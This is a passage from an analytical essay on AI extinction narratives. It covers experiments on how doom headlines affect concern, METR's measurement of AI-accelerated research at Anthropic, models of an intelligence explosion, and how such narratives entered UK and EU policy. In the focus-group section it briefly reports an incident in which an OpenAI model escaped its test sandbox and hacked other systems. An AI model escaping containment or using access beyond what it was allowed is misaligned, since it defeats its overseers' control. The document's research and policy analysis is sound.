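People who object to the story also keep it in the news. In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and a week later the *Washington Post* ran a dismissive article about these fears spreading at elite universities. *Big bang, low bar* answered the editorial in another journal. In September 2026, Linehan (2026) complained in the *Irish Times* article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the coverage left readers short of answers, and the American radio programme *On the Media* broadcast *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026). A study that counts mentions of extinction would include all of these, as well as Bode's attack on the press for mentioning it so often.

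## What experiments show about the effects of doom narratives

Many critics of extinction warnings argue that attention to speculative future risks takes attention or resources from present harms such as biased software. Experiments that randomly assign people to read different texts can test the part of this displacement claim that is about individual readers.

### Three studies of extinction headlines

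Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the main test. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody could take part twice.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The control group read no headlines. The headlines were real, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

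In February, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up a harm's probability with its severity, so in May they asked instead how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without the correction, three or four of those would be likely to look significant by chance.

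| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

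The extinction headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings rose by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, or about 6 per cent of its range. On the ten-point version, the rise was about 3 per cent of the range and was no longer significant after the correction.

The same headlines did not significantly reduce concern about present harms. The study is unlikely to have been too small to detect a fall, since the June figures imply that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point measures is improbable. In May, however, the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and differs from the June result by more than chance would usually produce. The May sample included Britons, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while participants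 in June rated them all. Either difference might explain the gap, but the larger June study did not reproduce the fall.

In June, all four groups rated immediate harms above existential ones for both capability and likelihood. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes people as much more worried about present risks, but none of the three questions measured worry. The likelihood question covered only the next ten years, so someone who expected a catastrophe in thirty years would have given it a low rating, whereas biased software already exists. Participants rated the two kinds of harm about equally when asked how significant each outcome would be if it happened.

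### How far arguments move people

Fuller arguments might persuade people more than headlines do. In 2024 AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of AI researchers, tested such arguments on about 570 Americans in four polls, 500 of them in the main one. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the chance again.

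In the main poll, 65 per cent of participants did not change their estimate, 20 per cent raised it and 15 per cent lowered it. The average rose by only about 1.3 per cent. If the roughly 175 people who changed their estimates had chosen a direction by tossing a coin, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 7 per cent of the time.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling argument, but it ranked third from last at raising their estimates. How compelling people find a message is therefore a poor guide to whether it changes their beliefs.

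Counterarguments had a much larger effect. In the first poll, each argument had objections listed below it, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. Newspaper readers often see warnings and rebuttals together, so tests of warnings alone may overstate the effect of news coverage.

The least persuasive argument was that experts take the risk seriously, although campaigners use it constantly. Its text gave 5 per cent as an example of the chance that experts put on extinction. One reader suggested that this number pulled people's answers down towards it, which is plausible because the median participant's initial estimate was 11 per cent. AI Impacts calls the study "small and scrappy" and did not check it carefully for errors.

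Longer exposure may have a larger effect, though the evidence is weaker. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of people before and after a Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The event lasted about an hour and included objections from the moderator. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. It rose by 12 points among those who had heard only a little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

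The study had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, and people who had just heard him may have felt some pressure to agree. Even so, 61 per cent of the audience did not change their views after an hour with a leading advocate.

### Complements and substitutes

One worry about AI could strengthen another or take its place. Economists call goods that are related in these ways complements and substitutes.

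Stories about extinction may also increase concern about AI's immediate harms, by making people warier of AI in general and so readier to believe that it discriminates or spreads lies. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's February result, in which extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, nearly two-thirds of the increase for existential harm. The June figures were in the same direction but too weak to confirm the idea.

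Worries are substitutes if people have a fixed amount of concern to divide among them. Hoes and Gilardi used rating scales, which let a participant give every harm the top score, so their questions could not detect the displacement that occurs when people have to choose. They could detect a subtler kind, in which biased software comes to seem trivial compared with the end of the world. In May, immediate harms seemed more likely but less important to participants, which looks like a mixture of the two models, but neither change appeared again in June.

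In a forced-choice experiment, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*) showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a set of 18 and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times. Messages about jobs and children scored highest, and messages about existential risk scored lowest.

This method ranks messages against each other, so one can gain only if others lose. It shows which message a campaign should choose if it can afford only one advertisement, a sensible question for Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI. But a message that comes last might still make people more concerned than they would have been without it, so the ranking doesn't show that talk of extinction reduces concern about jobs.

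The order of the messages may matter too. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups whose members recorded their reactions to scripts about AI. In July, the script supported its warnings of catastrophe by citing Musk, Altman and Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August, it began with jobs, privacy and harm to children, then described a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment and hacked other systems. It turned to catastrophe only after that, and participants found the danger much more believable than in July.

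This suggests that present harms can make future ones more credible, which is the reverse of the effect Hoes and Gilardi tested. But Engagious did not assign people to the scripts at random, and it changed other parts of the script between the two rounds.

The complements model fits outcomes that have no fixed limit, such as how dangerous people think AI is, or whether they support a rule that covers several harms at once. The substitutes model fits outcomes that do have a limit, such as space on a front page, time in an afternoon of committee hearings or money in a grant budget. Even these limits can grow. If a legislature holds two hearings on AI, one of them about discrimination, and public alarm raises the total to six, with two about discrimination, then discrimination's share of the hearings falls from a half to a third, but the number of hearings about it doubles.

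### Support for regulation, pauses and military spending

People can become more worried about AI without wanting the government to do anything new. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment by Johanna, an Oxford master's student, that measured both worry and support for new government action among 1,200 Americans. She compared a control group with people who read one of three articles on catastrophic risk: one that was frightening, one that was hopeful about efforts to reduce the risk, and one that moved from fear to hope.

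The frightening article raised perceptions of risk the most. Nine per cent of its readers rated existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, but the differences among them were not significant. One reason may be that readers found the frightening article less credible, and their support for regulation also depended on whether they thought it would work. The frightening article had a clearer advantage in raising support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

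Johanna used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the text could have caused the differences. She also warns that she tested too many things without robust hypotheses. Her safest result is the comparison with the control group, which suggests that warnings of catastrophe can increase support for regulation, whatever their tone.

Messages about a race with China have had less effect. In a survey published in 2019 by AI governance researchers at Oxford, every participant first read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, some then read an article urging the United States to stay ahead, others read a warning from Musk that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and others read a similar warning with an appeal from Hawking to use AI for the good of all.

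Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with more investment in military AI by 27 per cent. The call to stay ahead had little effect, but this result is hard to interpret because the control group had also read about an arms race, and that story may already have influenced everyone. A better test would leave the arms race out of the control group's text.

Survey participants' support for military investment was almost unrelated to their support for cooperation with China (a correlation of −0.05), even though the two policies look like substitutes. Participants who read the article quoting Musk were more likely to see them as alternatives.

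Pollsters have more recently asked voters to choose between stricter rules for AI and keeping the lead over China. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most American voters surveyed in April 2026 preferred the stricter rules. Because the survey wasn't an experiment, it can't show whether mentioning China lowered support for the rules. To find out, pollsters would have to ask a random half of the voters the same question without mentioning China.

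### From readers to newsrooms and legislatures

Critics who make the displacement claim often worry more about institutions than about individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike descriptions of AI, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals. It treats the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

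Timing alone can't show whether talk of extinction caused the effects that critics attribute to it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the displacement claim step by step and considers this causal question for each effect. For example, investment in AI and fear of extinction both grew after ChatGPT's release, and ChatGPT could have caused both. A direct test has to vary the warnings while keeping the technology the same.

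Repeated exposure is the easiest to test. Researchers could pay several thousand people to read a weekly digest of AI news for six months, and randomly vary how many of its items were about extinction. They would measure concern about present harms, and actions such as donations, both during the six months and some weeks after the last issue. The comparison group should read other AI news instead of nothing, because in actual news coverage a story about extinction takes the place of another story. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) made this kind of comparison with AI experts, some of whom read warnings while others read a *Wired* article about AI that did not mention existential risk.

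Even a six-month study would measure only the effect of additional warnings. Hoes and Gilardi's control group had lived through the coverage of 2023, and some of its members had probably already formed a view.

To test whether stories about extinction take newspaper space from stories about present harms, researchers could ask working editors to choose up to five AI stories from a list. A random half of the editors would see a story about extinction in place of a minor product announcement. If those editors chose fewer stories about discrimination or privacy than the other editors did, the extinction story would have displaced such stories. Researchers could then check the result by comparing real newspapers' coverage of present harms before and after an unexpected event, such as Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

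*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff 2023) shows how legislators can be studied in a field experiment. Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Some emails contained a story about AI, some contained expert information, and some only described the think tank. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by counting clicks on links and registrations for a webinar. Compared with the plain description, stories increased engagement by 34 per cent and expert information by 28 per cent. The difference between the two is too small to show that stories work better than expert information.

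Schiff and Schiff explained in *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) that the emailed stories were about either competition with China or Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Legislators responded equally to the economic and ethical emails, so in 2021 a present harm could interest them as much as a geopolitical race. None of the emails was about extinction, and each office received only one version, so the experiment could not show whether interest in one subject reduces interest in another.

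A modified version of the experiment could test whether extinction warnings draw legislators' attention away from present harms. Every office would be invited to a briefing on facial recognition. A week earlier, a random third would have received a warning about extinction with an invitation to a separate briefing, another third an email about an unrelated AI topic with a similar invitation, and the rest nothing. The unrelated email would control for the possibility that offices ignore the later invitation simply because they are tired of emails about AI. If the extinction warning lowered attendance at the facial recognition briefing by more than the unrelated email did, it would have drawn attention away from a present harm. If attendance rose, concern about extinction would have increased attention to a present harm, even among people with very little time.

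## What measurements of AI-assisted research do to the charge of hype

People who call the intelligence explosion hype usually mean both that the story serves somebody's interests and that it is false. Measurements of how much AI systems now contribute to AI research are relevant to both claims. A sociologist who ignored them would overstate the influence of money, ideology or religion, since people may repeat the story partly because they can see some of it happening. But the measurements can explain only recent belief, because companies published most of them in 2026.

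### AI's share of the work

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues collects the main figures. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. AI systems completed 1 per cent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August. OpenAI and Google describe similar changes in more general terms. The systems still fail at some of this work. GPT-6, for example, cannot complete some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days.

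An intelligence explosion could result from a feedback loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. Chan and colleagues estimate how large the first increase in that workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. Models used about 500,000 tokens on each research task lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, a day's tokens could match the daily output of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times lower or higher. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes AI systems that are as good as human experts and cost no more to run than current ones. No such systems exist yet.

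Four things could slow or stop the loop. The first is diminishing returns, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and extra researchers duplicate one another's work. Computing power and data may also run short. An explosion through software alone looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but the available evidence does not settle whether they do. Some tasks may be hard to automate, which would leave people as the bottleneck. Finally, some processes take time, such as training runs, which can last three months or more.

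Chan and colleagues can put a number only on diminishing returns. For the other three frictions, they call the evidence mixed, indirect or missing.

### A small model of the loop

That number comes from an equation that economists use to study innovation. In it, software improves at a rate proportional to A^(1−b) × L^a, where A is the quality of AI software and L is research labour. The exponent a measures how much extra labour helps, and b measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better.

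After full automation the researchers are software, so L is proportional to A. Substituting A for L makes the rate of improvement proportional to A^(1+a−b). Dividing by A gives the growth rate, which is proportional to A^(a−b). As A increases, growth speeds up if a is larger than b and slows down if a is smaller. The ratio a/b is called the returns to research effort, or r, so the dividing line is r = 1.

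The table uses b = 0.5 for easy arithmetic, not as an estimate. The last column assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use for the current pace of software progress.

| r | a | Growth rate after ten doublings of A | Time taken by the ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | Half the starting rate | 63 months |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | Unchanged | 45 months |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | Twice the starting rate | 34 months |
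| 1.9 | 0.95 | About 23 times the starting rate | 16 months |

Even in the top row, software becomes about a thousand times better in just over five years. That would transform the industry, but it would not be an explosion, because progress slows throughout.

The values 1.2 and 1.9 are the lowest and highest of three central estimates that Ho and Whitfill published in 2025, each for a different subfield of AI. All three are above 1, but their 90 per cent intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these intervals include values below 1, which would mean that progress fades.

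The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on b. Averaging across the three subfields, Chan and colleagues get a = 1.40 and b = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Ten doublings then raise the growth rate about fifteenfold. If b were 0.5 and r were the same, they would raise it only about fourfold. With the averaged figures, progress would be ten times as fast as now within about a year and a half of full automation.

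Ho and Whitfill's estimates could be wrong in either direction. Computing power grew along with the number of researchers in the years they studied, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have depended on bigger computers, which would make the true r lower. The estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make the true r higher. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the researchers named on published papers, a rough stand-in for the staff of secretive companies. Nobody has tested the equation on growth this fast. Taken literally, it allows infinite progress in a finite time, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, but physical limits must eventually push r below 1.

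The model also assumes full automation and doesn't predict whether that will happen. Chan and colleagues write that AI's productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion, though they think newer systems are getting close.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating whether AI progress had already sped up. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

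The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

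Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that unreleased models show progress did not just jump once and then return to its old pace. In his view, the released models alone could have fit that pattern, so outsiders could easily have missed the change.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, and thinks other factors probably contributed to the change in late 2025. If the 80 per cent refers to the added speed, without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. The 80 per cent estimate is the least certain number in the assessment, because METR could not compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that did not use AI tools.

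The assessment also shows that counts of output can be misleading. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025, but the company's models were not improving nearly eight times as fast.

### From a faster pace to an explosion

If Anthropic's pace stays doubled, the company will make two years' worth of progress every year. METR measured an acceleration, but an intelligence explosion, which requires the pace to keep rising, is still a forecast.

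Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment, which found evidence both for and against compounding. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But it also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life".

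Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company meets a threshold for dramatic acceleration when it observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Early in November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment and thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic amended its securities filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Because the filing relies on a prediction, it doesn't prove that dramatic acceleration has already happened.

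*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) points out that each of the main claims about superintelligence combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. Anthropic's figures support the view about direction, that AI is taking over AI research and making it faster. They provide much less evidence about whether this will produce machines far beyond human ability within a few years.

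### The case that the loop is too weak

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects progress to be very fast compared with almost any other technology. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that AI can automate only short stretches of research, that each gain in AI's ability produces a smaller gain in speed, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power.

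In September, Naam also wrote that he saw no sign of acceleration, a claim that METR's results have since weakened. The results don't refute his other arguments, because a loop can speed up research and still be too weak to run by itself. Chan and colleagues agree that the loop is too weak today, but they disagree with Naam about how far it falls short. Naam concedes that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

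The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion by looking at spending. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises their work: AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress costs more than the last, and good ideas are probably getting harder to find. They accept the measured acceleration but still doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion.

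The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects to the reasoning that leads from Anthropic's charts to superintelligence. He writes that people conflate six different things: delegating tasks to AI, automating those tasks, automating a whole process, making faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. He cites software engineering as a precedent. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off.

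Narayanan expects the same in research. People can hand a machine whatever they understand well enough to specify as a task, but the work between tasks is hard to formalise and will stay with humans. When his own group tested AI agents on open-ended research, they showed weaknesses in creativity and judgement. He gives this result little weight because newer systems might soon overcome those weaknesses. He worries more that individual scientists have been getting more productive while science as a whole slows down, and that AI could make this worse by giving everyone similar ideas.

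The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith also quotes, thinks AI research is much like mathematics. Computers can check the results, so AI systems can practise thousands of times, and he expects them to go from poor to superhuman as abruptly as they did in mathematics. Patel and Narayanan disagree about what AI research mostly consists of. The human bottleneck will disappear if the research is a series of problems with checkable answers, but people may remain the bottleneck for much longer if it depends on choosing which problems matter. METR's estimate can't be used to settle the disagreement, because it covers well-specified tasks, where both men would expect AI to do well.

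Smith himself doubts that the explosion is the right thing to argue about. In his introduction to Naam's essay, he wrote that AI is already superhuman in many respects and that the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" whether or not there is an explosion first. If he is right, much of what people fear from an explosion could also arrive through ordinary rapid progress. But a society with fourteen years to prepare would still be better placed than one with a few months. Chan and colleagues give the example of engineered viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time.

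Smith's complaint is also some evidence about agendas. He reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco or reads on technology blogs centres on an explosion of this kind. This is one writer's impression, but it matches what researchers at the leading companies told interviewers in 2025.

### Evidence from interested parties

Most of these figures come from companies that stand to gain if people believe them. Chan and colleagues' paper has 22 authors, four of whom list affiliations with OpenAI, Microsoft or Anthropic. One of the four, Clark, also co-wrote the Anthropic report that supplied the figure for AI-written code. METR published its assessment two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and an investor who thinks Anthropic's AI is speeding up the company's research has a reason to pay more for the shares.

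METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. But it had already criticised Anthropic in May, when METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

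The redactions are a bigger problem. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers. That reason is credible, since methods that speed up research are valuable secrets, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. Mowshowitz infers that METR saw a stronger case than it could publish. That inference is uncertain, because METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety work and making its models more capable.

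In August, Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about the speed-up from AI, although one would expect it to exaggerate in public if commercial interest explained these claims. Its public risk report put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite and described a figure above two as plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed that factor-of-two threshold.

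Someone who favors the commercial explanation could reply that companies also have reasons to play down their progress, since crossing a threshold in their own safety policies invites scrutiny. That may be true, but it makes the explanation as hard to test here as it was for companies' warnings. Outside measurement is a better way to find out, and the reporting rules and audits that Chan and colleagues propose would make progress harder to exaggerate or hide.

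Some of Anthropic's harshest critics do not think it is exaggerating. On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Their accusation is most serious if Anthropic could succeed, whereas the charge of hype assumes that it is overselling what it has. A critic can fairly call the company both reckless and boastful, but its race is less dangerous to the extent that its claims are inflated.

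### Beliefs that followed the numbers

In November 2026, many people revised their forecasts in response to METR's assessment, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecast and now expected an intelligence explosion to start in 2027, according to jefftk (2026) in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The news also prompted jefftk to return to Good's 1965 paper.

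METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Their surprise makes the measurement more credible, since people who merely wanted to confirm a story would have expected this result.

Those who revised their forecasts were mostly people who already followed the subject closely. Everyone else got a simpler version of the finding, such as AP's (2026) summary that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is broader than METR's claim about well-specified tasks. It is also easy to accept evidence for a story one already finds plausible. A harder test will be whether the same people move their predicted dates later just as readily if a future assessment finds that progress has slowed.

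## Whether the narratives have shaped laws and official language

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered US government agencies to replace the words "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". A week earlier, at the United Nations, he had compared warnings that AI will kill everyone to a hoax. The vocabulary of these narratives will therefore appear much more often in US government documents after September, but the increase will show little about what officials believe.

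A good case that a narrative influenced a decision needs more than matching words. It has four parts:

- The narrative's terms or claims appear in the official text.
- A particular person or document carried them there.
- The decision differs from the one that other motives would have produced.
- The measure took effect.

Comparing the narrative's influence with that of other motives is the hardest part, because nobody can observe what a government would have done if Good and Bostrom had never written. One partial substitute is to compare the same government's policy shortly before and after it adopted the narrative. Another is to ask whether people who reject the narrative wanted the same measure, since if they did, it might well have passed anyway.

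### What manifestos can show

*The Stories We Govern By*, a 2025 conference paper by Oldenburg and Papyshev, tries to connect narratives with governance by comparing one manifesto from each of three camps. *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents people worried about existential risk. Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) represents accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. *Research Philosophy* (2022), by Gebru's institute, DAIR, represents critical scholars. The paper applies the same questions to each text along four dimensions.

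| Dimension | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Superintelligence with the wrong goals wipes out humanity | Growth in intelligence and energy brings abundance | Technology serves marginalised communities, which may also refuse it |
| Social order and values | Survival comes first, and everyone loses if control fails | Entrepreneurs and markets create progress, and regulators obstruct it | Care, solidarity and shared authorship replace market values |
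| Role of science and technology | Machines take over research and outrun people | Technology can solve every material problem | Research is political and should follow communities' needs |
| Determinism or agency | Catastrophe, unless governments build an international "off switch" | Prosperity, unless governments get in the way | Deeper inequality, unless communities resist |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy it proposes. That is too broad a use of "deterministic", since a forecast that something bad will happen unless people act gives them a reason to act. MIRI and DAIR both wrote their texts to get people to act.

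The study also can't show that the manifestos affected any government, as Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge. They write that it is unclear whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or other channels, and suggest interviews to find out. MIRI published *The Problem* after the European Union had passed its AI Act, so only older versions of its ideas could have influenced that law. Oldenburg and Papyshev also find deterministic thinking in the official policies of the EU, Britain, the United States, Brazil, Russia and China, but a feature shared by six such different governments doesn't show which manifesto, if any, influenced any one of them.

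Two studies examine sources closer to government. Bakiner (2023) analysed 302 responses to the EU's draft AI Act and found that different groups had conflicting views of what AI is and how far law can steer it. Comparing those responses with later amendments would be a direct way to look for groups that brought the narratives into the law. Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) read the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four presented AI as inevitable and disruptive but had different plans for it.

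### The Bletchley summit and a British institute

The British government's language about AI changed unusually fast. In March 2023 it published a white paper that promised a "pro-innovation approach" to regulating AI and mentioned existential risk only in passing. In October Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, said in a speech that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, through the kind of AI sometimes called "super intelligence". He quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction but added that people did not need to lose sleep over it yet. The following week he hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

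At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration also covered bias and privacy, but not everyone accepted the summit's emphasis. Wang (2024) recalls in *Contesting AI Safety* that Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, used the occasion to ask of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, "is that not existential for her?"

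The people who brought these narratives into government are easy to identify. Sunak quoted one of them, and another was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had called in the *Financial Times* that April for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". In June the government put him in charge of what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. O'Sullivan writes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that some of the taskforce's members had documented links to effective altruism.

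Sunak also wanted Britain to become the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, and a country that had recently left the EU had reasons to look for a leading role. National ambition explains why he would host an AI summit, but not why he chose loss of control and weapons as its subjects when trade or innovation would have suited his white paper better. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before that white paper, and the model alarmed people who had never read Bostrom, so the technology probably explains part of the change. But the same government, with the same economic interests, adopted the story within months, which is better evidence of influence than exists for most of the other cases.

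The story influenced the summit's agenda and the new institute. The summit produced no binding rules, and companies voluntarily let the institute test their models.

In February 2025 a Labour government renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime as the institute's concerns and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech, although Oldenburg and Papyshev list bias among its near-term topics. Later that year the institute launched a research programme on alignment. The new name therefore came with less attention to bias, a present harm, while work on extreme risks continued. Counting the word "safety" in British documents would have wrongly suggested a retreat from the frightening narrative about AI.

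### Bletchley's words in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 regulated uses of AI. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and imposed duties on "high-risk" uses in areas like hiring, education and policing. The version that became law in 2024 also has a chapter on general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that carry "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The model's developer must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

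The narrative's claims appear in the Act's recitals, the explanatory preamble that guides courts but is not binding. Recital 110 lists models "self-replicating" or "training other models" among possible systemic risks, which is about as close as a major law has come to describing Good's machine. It also lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same ten words are in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had signed about a month before the EU's negotiators reached their deal. The wording on self-replication closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 governments published two days before the Bletchley summit. This trail of documents is unusually clear, but it shows only where officials got the phrases.

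The EU would probably have passed some rules on general-purpose models without any fear of superintelligence. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, which regards talk of AGI as a sales pitch, organised an appeal for the Act to cover these models, and Gebru supported it. Their reasons were present harms such as discrimination. France, Germany and Italy resisted strict rules late in the negotiations, partly to protect their own AI companies. The computing threshold and the list of catastrophic hazards are harder to explain without fear of superintelligence.

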